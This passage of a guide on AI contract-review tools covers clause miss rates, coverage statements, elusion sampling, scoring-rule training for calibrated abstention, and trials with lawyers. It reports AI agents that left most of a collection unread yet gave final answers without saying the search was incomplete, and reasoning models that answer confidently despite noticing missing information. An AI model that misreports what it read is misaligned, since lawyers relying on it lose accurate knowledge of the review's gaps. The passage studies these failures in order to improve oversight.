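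A low miss rate is not enough to recommend a model, so a buyer should also ask for the rate of false findings. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly reported that a clause was absent, but its very low F1 shows that the text it returned was mostly wrong or incomplete. The miss rate also leaves out partial answers, such as a response that gives only one of three warranty disclaimers.

Averages also hide the worst categories. GPT 4.1 mini had an F1 score of around 90 for governing law, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Uncapped liability includes exceptions to a cap, such as the one in the supply agreement that refers to Section 9.

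In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, on all 510 contracts in the collection that ContractEval took its 102 from. Each model answered the 41 questions three times per contract. The last column below is calculated from the published rates, which imply that about 32% of the questions had a relevant clause.

| Model | Present clauses missed | Absent clauses reported | Share of "not present" answers that were wrong |
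|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | about 3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | about 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | about 8% |

At these rates, GPT-5.2 would miss one or two of the roughly 13 clause types in an average contract. Llama 3.3 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, because it rarely reported a clause that was not there. But it missed 52.8% of numeric clauses, a group that includes liability caps, and was the model most likely to miss a cap.

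Models released since then may miss fewer clauses. But this collection has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on its contracts and could do worse on a client's own documents.

### Long contracts and terms in several places

A tool can read every page of a document and still miss a contradiction between two sections. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. One document, a software licence and development agreement, capped an indemnity in one section and removed the cap for data breaches in another. When each of ten models read the whole document alone, nine missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions, and the tenth missed almost all of them.

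Fukui then divided each document among five copies of the same model and combined their reports. The nine models now missed between 74% and 100% of the contradictions. The section labels given to the copies did not match the documents, but in a rerun with correct labels on two of them, the share of contradictions found fell similarly, from 87.5% to 15.0%. The copies had no information about one another, and no model read the whole document at the end. A tool that adds a full reading should do better, so a buyer needs to know whether the product includes one.

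In large collections, the model may leave most of the text unread. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested how well AI agents could find every item of a given kind in ten collections from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The agents could write their own search programs. On samples containing half of each collection, GPT-6.1-Sol found 62.8% of the relevant items, GPT-6-Astra 69.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 81.9%. All three did very well on the contract clauses, probably because a model could read almost all of that collection at once, which it could not do with a portfolio of thousands of contracts.

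The two GPT agents mostly read a small sample, wrote search rules, ran them over the whole collection and checked only some of the matches. In one run, GPT-6.1-Sol returned 2,057 correct items but had not read 1,523 of them. In 184 of the two agents' 200 runs, the final message contained no warning that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 included a warning that its results might be incomplete. Lawyers therefore can't rely on a model's account of what it read, and the software around the model should record which pages were sent to the model.

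Reading every document doesn't have to be expensive. GPT-6-Luna did it for $29 and found 80.8% of the relevant items, compared with a cost of $317 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6-Luna also returned more irrelevant items, which someone would have to sort out.

### A coverage statement for the supply agreement

A coverage statement tells the lawyer what the tool searched, what it searched for, and where it stopped. Suppose the playbook produces 36 questions and the lower half of page 27 is a poor scan. The statement could read:

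> **This review is incomplete because Schedule 4 is missing and half of page 27 is unreadable.** One model read all the other text together: pages 1–26 and 28–40, the upper half of page 27, and Schedules 1–3. Text recognition failed on the lower half of page 27 [link to the page], so a clearer copy is needed. Schedule 4, which the agreement mentions twice [links], was not supplied. The tool asked 36 questions. It found a term for 29 and no term for five: audit rights, exclusivity, change of control, minimum purchases and agreed damages for delay. The other two depend on Schedule 4 and have no answer. The tool followed 58 of 61 references to their end. Two of the others lead to Schedule 4, and the third, in the exception to the liability cap, leads to Section 9, which covers notices and does not fit. The tool found no definition of "claim". It did not ask whether the data-loss term is acceptable,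 because the playbook has no position on it. It also did not ask whether the agreement complies with competition or tax law, or about anything else outside the playbook.

The five "no term" answers apply only to the text the tool read. It did not read Schedule 4, which could contain a minimum purchase term, so the answer on minimum purchases should include the note "not searched in Schedule 4" wherever it appears, including in any table the lawyer exports. Otherwise the warning will be lost when someone copies the answer into an email.

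The software can detect a missing schedule by comparing the schedules the agreement mentions with the files it received. It should also mark the gap in the text it sends to the model. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing removed text but did much better when a placeholder showed where something was missing. That experiment did not involve missing schedules, but inserting "Schedule 4 not supplied" takes almost no effort.

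Counting cross-references takes more care because, as *CRAwLeR* (2026) notes, one legal passage often refers to a second, which refers to a third, and some references lead to other documents. A tool that follows only the first link should not report the reference as followed.

No published trial appears to have tested whether a coverage statement makes lawyers look for what a tool missed. The statement could reassure them too much, since "read" means only that the text reached the model. It should therefore list the gaps first and let the lawyer open an unread page or request a missing file from the line that reports it.

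### Estimate misses with an elusion test

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem in electronic disclosure (called discovery in the United States), where each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents from collections that may contain millions. Software sorts the documents, and the lawyers need to know how many relevant ones it discarded. WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology Assisted Review* (2026) describes elusion testing as a common method, in which lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones that "eluded" the software.

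A firm can apply the same test to a portfolio of contracts. It draws a random sample of "not found" answers, and for each one a lawyer searches the whole contract for the clause. Suppose the lawyers check 300 answers and find no missed clause. If 1% of all the "not found" answers were wrong, there would be only about a 5% chance of this result. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are wrong, which could still mean about 100 missed clauses among 10,000 answers.

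| Misses in a sample of 300 | 95% upper bound | Possible misses among 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 160 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 260 |

The firm has to draw the sample from the "not found" answers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking the items a system returned, however many, cannot put a useful upper limit on how many it missed. A system could return the same correct findings for two portfolios but miss nothing in one and hundreds of clauses in the other.

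A tool can miss a large share of the relevant clauses even when few of its "not found" answers are wrong. Suppose a firm uses a tool to check 10,100 contracts for an exception to the liability cap, and the tool finds 100 exceptions and reports none in the other 10,000 contracts. If 1% of those 10,000 answers are wrong, the tool has missed 100 exceptions and found only half of the total. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example from disclosure in which only 5% of the discarded documents were relevant, yet the review had found only 55% of all the relevant ones. For rare and valuable clauses, a firm should take a separate sample for each clause type and estimate the share of existing clauses the tool found.

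*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns against drawing new samples until the tool passes. If 1% of answers are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about 5% of the time. A firm that draws five such samples has a 22% chance of getting at least one without errors, even if the tool hasn't improved. The firm should settle on the tool, the questions and the sample size before anyone looks at the results.

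The lawyers who check the sample can miss clauses too. If they notice only 80% of the clauses the tool missed, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.25%, not 1%. They may also search less carefully if they know the tool found nothing in any of the contracts. The firm can mix in some contracts that contain the clause and see whether the lawyers find it.

An elusion test also misses clauses lost at other stages of the review. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample suggested that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who examined a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, put the figure at 64%. The software had discarded no relevant documents in the sample, but human reviewers had wrongly rejected some that it showed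 them. The article comes from an adviser to claimants, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing litigation also refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

In contract review, the equivalent losses occur when a lawyer dismisses a clause that the tool found, or when the tool reports only some of the relevant clauses. A firm should also sample the answers where the tool found a clause, and check whether the contract contains anything more on the point.

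### Check a single bespoke contract directly

Sampling suits a portfolio because the firm wants to estimate how many clauses it has missed across thousands of answers. The client in the supply agreement wants to know whether this contract contains a minimum purchase clause, and the lawyer can check all the "no term" answers because there are only five.

A low miss rate on other contracts is only limited evidence that the tool missed nothing in this one. Even if each of the five answers had only a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of at least one miss. A bespoke agreement may also use wording that was rare in the portfolio. Williams similarly says that a judgment about one AI-drafted document does not carry over to another.

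Asking a second model "is anything missing?" is unlikely to solve the problem. Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes of the kind an AI system might write from a recorded consultation. They made pairs of notes, one complete and one with a planted error, and checked whether a model scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would do in 50% of pairs. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

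The models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and checked the note for each one. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Another caught 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%, and named the missing fact. Both still missed most omissions and failed when the fact appeared again elsewhere in the note.

The same method could work for contracts. The tool would go through the agreement section by section, list every right, duty, limit and exception, and check whether a finding covers each one. Because it starts from the contract rather than the playbook, it could also bring up a term that nobody thought to ask about. Nobody appears to have tested it on contracts, and the results with clinical notes suggest that it would still leave many gaps.

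For the supply agreement, the lawyer should first obtain Schedule 4 and a readable copy of page 27, then rerun the questions on the complete text. The tool can then show which sections no finding refers to, so the lawyer can read those in full. Reading 12 such pages at three minutes each would add 36 minutes. The lawyer should also search by hand for each of the five missing terms, trying different wordings, since "the customer shall order no fewer than" creates a minimum purchase without using that name.

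These checks can still miss an exception inside a section that already has a finding. If such an exception could cost the client £0.9 million, someone should read all 40 pages and the schedules, preferably before seeing the tool's list.

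## Train the tool to flag, abstain and escalate

If a lawyer asks whether Schedule 4 of a supply agreement meets the playbook, but the schedule is missing, the tool should request the file. Many language models would answer anyway because their training rewarded answering. Developers can change those rewards, and similar methods can make the model's confidence scores more accurate.

### Why models guess

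Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 points on average, and even a wild guess scores higher on average than declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep making things up after training meant to stop them. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its marking guide such a reply might still score below a passable answer with invented facts.

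If a wrong answer instead loses nine points and an abstention scores zero, a guess at 70% confidence earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 points on average.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, marked for accuracy | Average score, with −9 for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −2.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Answering now raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%, the same threshold as in the cost rule when k is 10. The two schemes are the same if a review, which costs one unit, is scored as zero. Accepting a right finding then scores 1, because it saves the review. Accepting a wrong one also saves the review but does 10 units of harm, so it scores −9. In general, the penalty for accepting a wrong finding is k − 1, which is 4 for the address for notices, 49 for the renewal deadline and 179 for the liability cap.

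Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, since a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been told about. A contract tool could do this for each type of clause. But a model may ignore such an instruction if it hasn't been trained to follow it. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

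### Why the Brier score rewards an accurate probability

Training with a fixed penalty teaches the model one threshold, but a firm needs different thresholds for different clauses. A more flexible approach is to train the model to report an accurate probability and let the software apply the threshold. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the model the best score for reporting the true probability.

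The Brier score is the best-known example. It penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states confidence q in an answer whose true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the one before it is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Squaring is essential because, if the penalty were the absolute difference, it would average 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

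If a developer trains a model on the Brier score alone, the model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding one point for a right answer. When the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the answer most likely to be right earns the most on average.

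The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here because its penalty has no upper limit. If the reward used it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, even with accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

### Results with scoring-rule rewards

Damani and colleagues used their reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions, software scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. Every question came with eight paragraphs in total, so the length did not reveal whether a needed one was missing. The questions with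 missing paragraphs are reasonably similar to a contract with a missing schedule.

The table compares the new reward with one for correctness alone:

| | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, six other sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |
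| AUROC, six other sets of questions | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for choosing which answers to check. The new reward fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. However, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and a firm would have to recalibrate the scores on its own contracts. The ordinary model's token probabilities, which take less work to obtain, also did well on familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.72, but this fell to 0.60 on unfamiliar ones.

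Decision models can learn in a similar way. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open imitation of Jev's unpublished training method. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave that option. The reward is therefore 0.40 for a right choice given a probability of 0.60, and -0.95 for a wrong choice given 0.95. On average, this reward moves the probabilities in the same direction as the Brier score. It suits cases where the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right, for example whether an escalated question went to someone who could decide it. If lawyers have labelled the correct option, the developer can apply the Brier score directly.

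Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) published code for this direct method in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. Their model writes its reasoning, the software reads the probability the model assigns to each option, and training applies the Brier score to those probabilities. They compared this with rewarding correct answers alone, using four small models and a set of hard exam questions. When training rewarded correct answers alone, 60.6% to 68.5% of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.99. With the Brier score, the share was 0.3% to 1.2%. Accuracy also rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

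The researchers then looked for a cut-off that would keep an upper bound on the true error rate below 20%, as a careful firm would. They found such a cut-off in 10 of the 12 runs with the Brier score and in none of the 12 with ordinary training.

The results were weaker when models judged whether a proposed answer to a maths problem was right, a task closer to checking a tool's findings. After the new training, the smallest model's confidence scores better separated its errors from its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. A slightly larger model showed no significant change. Developers who train a checker this way should therefore measure its accuracy as well as its confidence scores.

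### Rewarding a model for judging itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state confidence that matches their internal confidence. The researchers estimated internal confidence from how consistently a model repeated a claim. During training, the model writes several answers, gives each sentence a confidence score, and predicts how well those scores match its internal confidence. The answers with the best match earn a reward, and the reward is larger if the model predicted the match accurately. Afterwards, a second model can turn the scores into hedges.

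The researchers trained on 2,000 general-knowledge questions and tested on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. A value of 1 means that stated and internal confidence match perfectly:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| A detailed prompt about uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training on examples with hedges | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
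| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The results in the last two rows are based on numerical scores, while the prompt and the training on examples produced hedges. When the second model turned the numbers into hedges, the results in the final row became 0.82 and 0.83, so the difference between numbers and hedges does not explain the gain.

For contract review, the method's main weakness is that it trains a model to report its internal confidence rather than how often it is right. A model that makes the same mistake every time, as models did in the earlier test with repeated runs, has high internal confidence, so it learns to report high confidence in a wrong answer. A firm that wants scores to track errors also needs lawyers' labels.

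### Reasoning training and abstention

Many current models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this training can make them worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some were ordinary maths and science problems with the facts deleted and only the final question kept. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from.

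When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems but declined unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less often. They also tested another model after each stage of its training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, reduced abstention. This is more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than a list of benchmarks. On questions with missing context, which are the most similar to a contract with a missing schedule, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few such questions.

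The models often mentioned the missing information in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models could tell which problems had no solution, although their answers did not reflect this.

These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models declined less reliably than the versions without reasoning training. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about items in the video game Minecraft that were newer than both the models' training and the documents they could search. Neither larger nor more recent models were significantly better at indicating that they lacked the answer. Without documents, turning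 on reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to do so and made none more likely.

With reasoning on, the models more often answered that the item did not exist. One answered that a new kind of horse armour gave no protection because the game had no such item. Thakur and colleagues' finding about reasoning no longer held if they counted these denials as abstentions. Developers of contract tools should not count such denials as abstentions, because a false report that "the agreement has no Schedule 4" could stop the lawyer from looking for the schedule.

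A single search of the documents raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 tests. When the model could search up to twice more if it judged the results insufficient, abstention fell in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. A tool that keeps searching the supply agreement for the contents of Schedule 4 may eventually accept a passage that looks close enough.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training steps on a single problem with a missing fact improved two small models across seven benchmarks. This worked better than prompting or training on a thousand examples. The models could already detect the missing information, and the training mainly stopped their written reasoning from overriding it. If this also holds for contracts, a tool may need little training to act on a gap it has detected. However, detecting that a 40-page agreement depends on an absent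 schedule is probably harder than noticing a gap in a short problem, and this training may not help with that.

### Learning from a decision model

A firm that can't send client documents to an outside service may want to train a model on its own computers. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir tried this with Qwen3-8B and 10,000 passages from court opinions. The task was again to pick the correct holding or "none". One version learned only to reproduce Jev's probabilities (distillation), and another learned from the correct answers. Each took about 90 minutes to train on one workstation.

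| Model | Accuracy | Wrong commitments | False abstentions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 | 0.023 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 | 0.056 |

The distilled model became better calibrated than its teacher, Jev, without any labels, but it also reproduced Jev's frequent false abstentions. Good calibration in a teacher model therefore does not guarantee that the distilled model will be useful.

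Training on labelled correct answers was worthwhile. The published rates imply that per 100 passages, the distilled model would make about 19 wrong citations and 17 unnecessary abstentions, while the model trained on correct answers would make about 20 and 5. The model trained on correct answers is better unless a wrong citation is at least 14 times as harmful as an unnecessary abstention. That figure is uncertain because Demir trained each version only once and the difference in wrong citations is less than one point. The model trained on correct answers also had a higher AUROC, which here measures how well its probability for "none" separated passages with and without a correct holding. This gives a firm more room to make it cautious by changing the threshold.

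### A training set of contracts

No published dataset appears to cover all the responses a model would need to give when reviewing the supply agreement. A developer could build one from past contracts by making pairs of examples that differ in only one respect, so that the model has to learn what changes the response.

| Kind of example | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear clause | The contract defines "claim" as the event that caused the loss: answer | The definition refers to the notice: give the other answer |
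| Ambiguous pair | The contract defines "claim": answer | Nothing defines it: flag both readings |
| Removed schedule | Schedule 4 is present: answer | Schedule 4 is missing: abstain and ask for it |
| Conflicting clauses | Two notice periods, one with priority: answer | Neither has priority: flag and quote both |
| Missing playbook position | The playbook covers data loss: compare | It does not: escalate to the partner responsible |

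The answerable and unanswerable versions must not differ in an irrelevant way that reveals which is which. Thakur and colleagues had their questions written by the model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording, and they removed cues such as "new" and "recently". If a developer deleted a schedule only when the question depended on it, the model could learn to abstain whenever any schedule was missing. Some examples should therefore lack a schedule that is irrelevant to the question, with a plain answer as the correct response.

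In the earlier experiment with hidden terms, models often picked the right term without seeing the contract. If the developer rewarded answers for matching the real Schedule 4, the tool would often earn rewards for guessing about a document it had not read. For examples where the schedule is missing, the developer should penalise any answer about its contents, even a correct one.

For the other findings, the reward can use the earlier cost figures: one unit of time and 20% of errors missed for a flag, three units and 5% for escalation. For a renewal deadline with k at 50, the rewards would be:

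| Response | Finding is right | Finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | −50 |
| Flag | −1 | −11 |
| Escalate | −3 | −5.5 |

At least three lawyers, and preferably five, should label each ambiguous or disputed example independently, and the developer should keep every label. During training, the developer can then draw one of those labels at random each time the example comes up. The model then gets its best average Brier score when its probabilities match the lawyers' split. Gao and colleagues used this method on short texts, each labelled by 100 people, and the model's probabilities moved closer to the split of opinion.

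A developer must also decide how many training examples should call for an abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decline and then explain what is missing, began with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. This mix gives the model plenty of practice at abstaining, but far fewer than half of the questions about a real contract lack an answer. The firm should therefore calibrate the finished tool on ordinary contracts, with answerable and unanswerable questions in their natural proportions.

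Training on clear clauses of many types also helps protect the model's other abilities. When Li and Wagle trained a 4-billion-parameter model only to sort customers' messages by intent, it improved at that task, but on a general test of decisions its score fell by 6.5 percentage points and its calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.134. Adding reasoning problems and long documents to the training, and training for fewer steps overall, reduced the loss to 1.3 points and the calibration error to 0.070.

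### Three ways the training can go wrong

A tool can avoid wrong answers by flagging or declining everything. Before training, Demir's Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate of wrong commitments in the table, but only because it chose "none" for most passages. Heavy penalties for wrong answers encourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model that answers every question and is right 80% of the time scores −1.0 on average, while one that always abstains scores 0. Training may therefore teach a weak model to stop answering before it has learned to read the clauses. The developer should count false abstentions throughout training, and could start with a smaller penalty and raise it as accuracy improves.

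Training can also teach a tool to hedge in boilerplate. In the experiment on metacognitive feedback, Liu and colleagues found that the model trained on examples with hedges repeated the same phrases and sentence structures, especially in long answers. The usual measure of whether hedges match internal confidence does not penalise repetition, so a contract tool could score well by adding "this clause may be open to interpretation" to every doubtful finding. Developers can check a flag by moving it to another clause. If it still makes sense there, it is too general. The reward should require each flag to identify the disputed words or the missing document.

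The third danger comes from training on people's preferences, because raters may prefer confident prose. In the earlier experiment with medical questions, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. But raters do not always prefer confidence. Preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question in *AbstentionBench*, and people in Liu and colleagues' study strongly preferred varied, well-placed hedges to repetitive ones. A developer can reduce the risk by having lawyers check each response against the contract and an agreed answer instead of asking which response they like better.

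Vendors should be equally careful with feedback from daily use. If a vendor trains the tool to treat every dismissed flag as a mistake, and busy lawyers dismiss correct flags for a week, the tool will learn to stop raising them.

### Prompts, external checks and training

Prompting is the cheapest option, and firms can use it on commercial models they cannot train. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that described when to decline. The model abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were wrong did not rise much. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that general requests to express uncertainty helped only slightly, but prompts telling the model to reflect on its confidence improved the match between its stated and internal confidence by up to 61%. However, when Thakur and colleagues used a strict prompt that allowed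 answers only from the supplied documents, models declined many questions they could have answered.

Damani and colleagues compared their Brier-score training with prompting and a separate checker, using the same base model. On unfamiliar questions, asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered calibration error only from 0.46 to 0.39. A second model trained to predict the first one's errors reached 0.24, close to the 0.21 from Brier-score training. But it was much worse at identifying which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.68, and it required training and running two large models.

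Training a model to abstain does not always beat applying a cut-off to an uncertainty score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared the two approaches on general-knowledge questions, with both methods in each comparison answering the same share of questions. One abstention-trained method was wrong on 29.0% of the questions it answered, compared with 23.6% for a simple cut-off. A second trained method did better than the cut-off, with 28.1% wrong compared with 31.4%. One practical advantage of a cut-off is that a firm can change it for each clause without retraining the model.

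Requiring a second, independent model to agree, as in Demir's earlier test, also needs no training, but it sends more passages to a person.

A firm that buys its tool can start without training it. The firm can use ordinary software to detect a missing schedule or playbook position, prompt the tool for both readings of a disputed word, and use a second model to check the exact wording of a clause. Training is most worthwhile for mistakes that remain after these measures, such as treating an ambiguous clause as clear, but only if the firm or its vendor has enough examples labelled by several lawyers.

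## Test the signals before and during use

A tool can be trained to ask for a missing Schedule 4, but it may not do so on a firm's client contracts, and a busy lawyer may not act on the request. The firm can check both by testing the tool alone, then testing lawyers who use it, and continuing to measure once real work begins.

### Test the tool alone

The firm should test the signals on contracts that were not used to train the tool, calibrate its scores or set its thresholds. These contracts should resemble the firm's ordinary work, including poor scans and drafts from the other side. Williams warns that results on clean text do not hold for a 500-page scanned record.

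Lawyers should answer the test questions before they see the tool's findings. In the trial with court files, pairs of annotators agreed on only 88% to 97% of answers about the five requirements that some files did not meet. Worledge and colleagues therefore collected a third set of answers and used the majority. A firm can do the same for plain facts, such as the address for notices, but it should keep every answer when its lawyers disagree about an ambiguous word such as "claim".

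The firm then calculates the tool's rates of wrong commitments and false abstentions, and its calibration for each clause type. It should also calculate what share of unreviewed findings would be wrong at several levels of lawyer review. This figure matters because tools with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

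In the earlier example of 100 findings, the lawyer reviews the findings with the lowest scores first:

| Findings reviewed | Findings accepted without review | Wrong findings among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 23 | 23% |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 9 | 15% |

Reviewing 40 findings lowers the error rate among the rest by only eight points. With a tool whose scores better separated right findings from wrong ones, the rate would fall much more, even if that tool also made 23 errors.

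Each result should include the number of findings it is based on, the kind of document, the governing law and the exact version of the tool. Without these details, a later reader could easily apply a good result on English supply agreements to a lease governed by New York law.

### Change one thing in the contract

A tool can score well by giving the usual answer without relying on the contract's wording. A paired test exposes this by running the tool on two versions of a contract that differ in one deliberate change. For the supply agreement, the first version could include Schedule 4 and define "claim" as the event that caused the loss.

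| Change | What should change in the output | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Schedule 4 | The tool abstains on questions that depend on it and asks for the file | Findings that do not depend on it |
| Delete a schedule that the question does not need | The coverage statement lists the gap | The answer to the question |
| Remove the definition of "claim" | One figure for the cap becomes two readings, each with its result | The quotation from the cap |
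| Replace "fees paid" with "fees payable" | The finding and the quotation | Findings on other clauses |
| Reorder the questions | Nothing | Every answer and flag |

A pair should count as a pass only if the tool handles both versions correctly. A tool that abstains on every question about Schedule 4 will respond correctly whenever the schedule is missing but will pass no pairs. If a tool answers correctly in 90% of cases with the schedule and abstains in 60% of cases without it, it passes between 50% and 60% of the pairs.

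The firm should also run some contracts twice without changing anything. Earlier tests showed that models sometimes answer identical requests differently, so the firm needs to know how often this happens before it attributes a difference to the edit.

*Better Call CLAUSE* describes a way to make such pairs in bulk. It used language models to alter more than 7,500 contracts by adding ambiguity, omitting terms, misusing terminology, breaking the structure or introducing inconsistencies. Each altered contract comes with a record of the original text, the new text and its location. A model then discarded weak alterations, and three language-technology experts checked a quarter of the rest and approved 98.58% of those. A firm that copies the method should have lawyers do the expert check, because a change that looks ambiguous to a computer scientist may have a settled legal meaning.

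The same benchmark shows why the unaltered versions are essential. When asked whether contracts contained any discrepancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for more than 90% of the altered commercial contracts, but the published figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered ones. That model is old, but a newer tool that flagged every contract would also score well on a test that included only flawed ones.

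### Compare three groups of reviewers

A tool can pass all these tests and still fail to help, because the lawyer has to notice the flag, understand it and change the advice. To measure this, the firm should randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first reviews the contracts without the tool, the second sees the tool's findings without flags or scores, and the third sees the findings with flags and scores. Comparing the second and third groups shows how the signals affect the reviews. The first group shows which errors lawyers avoid without the tool.

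Worledge and colleagues used this kind of baseline to measure over-reliance. For each wrong recommendation, they checked whether students with the tool accepted it and whether students without the tool judged the same point correctly. The two groups worked in separate rooms and answered the same questions on the same website, so only the recommendations and citations differed.

Their trial also shows how unaided reviewers can perform better in an experiment than they do at work. Unlike court staff, the students had a standard checklist and could spend more than twice as long on each case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had serious defects. The unaided students rejected requests far more often. A law firm should therefore give its control group the time and materials its lawyers normally have, or it may underestimate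 the tool's benefit.

The wrong findings in the trial should be mistakes the tool made in the first stage, shown with whatever flags it gave them. If the organisers invent errors and flag each one, they will test a perfect signal that no product can supply. The trial must include some wrong findings without flags and some right ones with flags. The contracts should also contain problems the tool missed altogether, so that the firm can see whether flags draw lawyers' attention away from the rest of the text.

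The main results are the share of wrong findings that reviewers catch, the share of right findings they accept, the time they take, and the problems they find in unflagged text. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that a test of error-catching must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Otherwise, a lawyer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. It adds that people must recognise which decisions belong to someone else. In the supply agreement, an associate who approves the data-loss term fails because that decision belongs to the partner, even if the partner would also have approved it.

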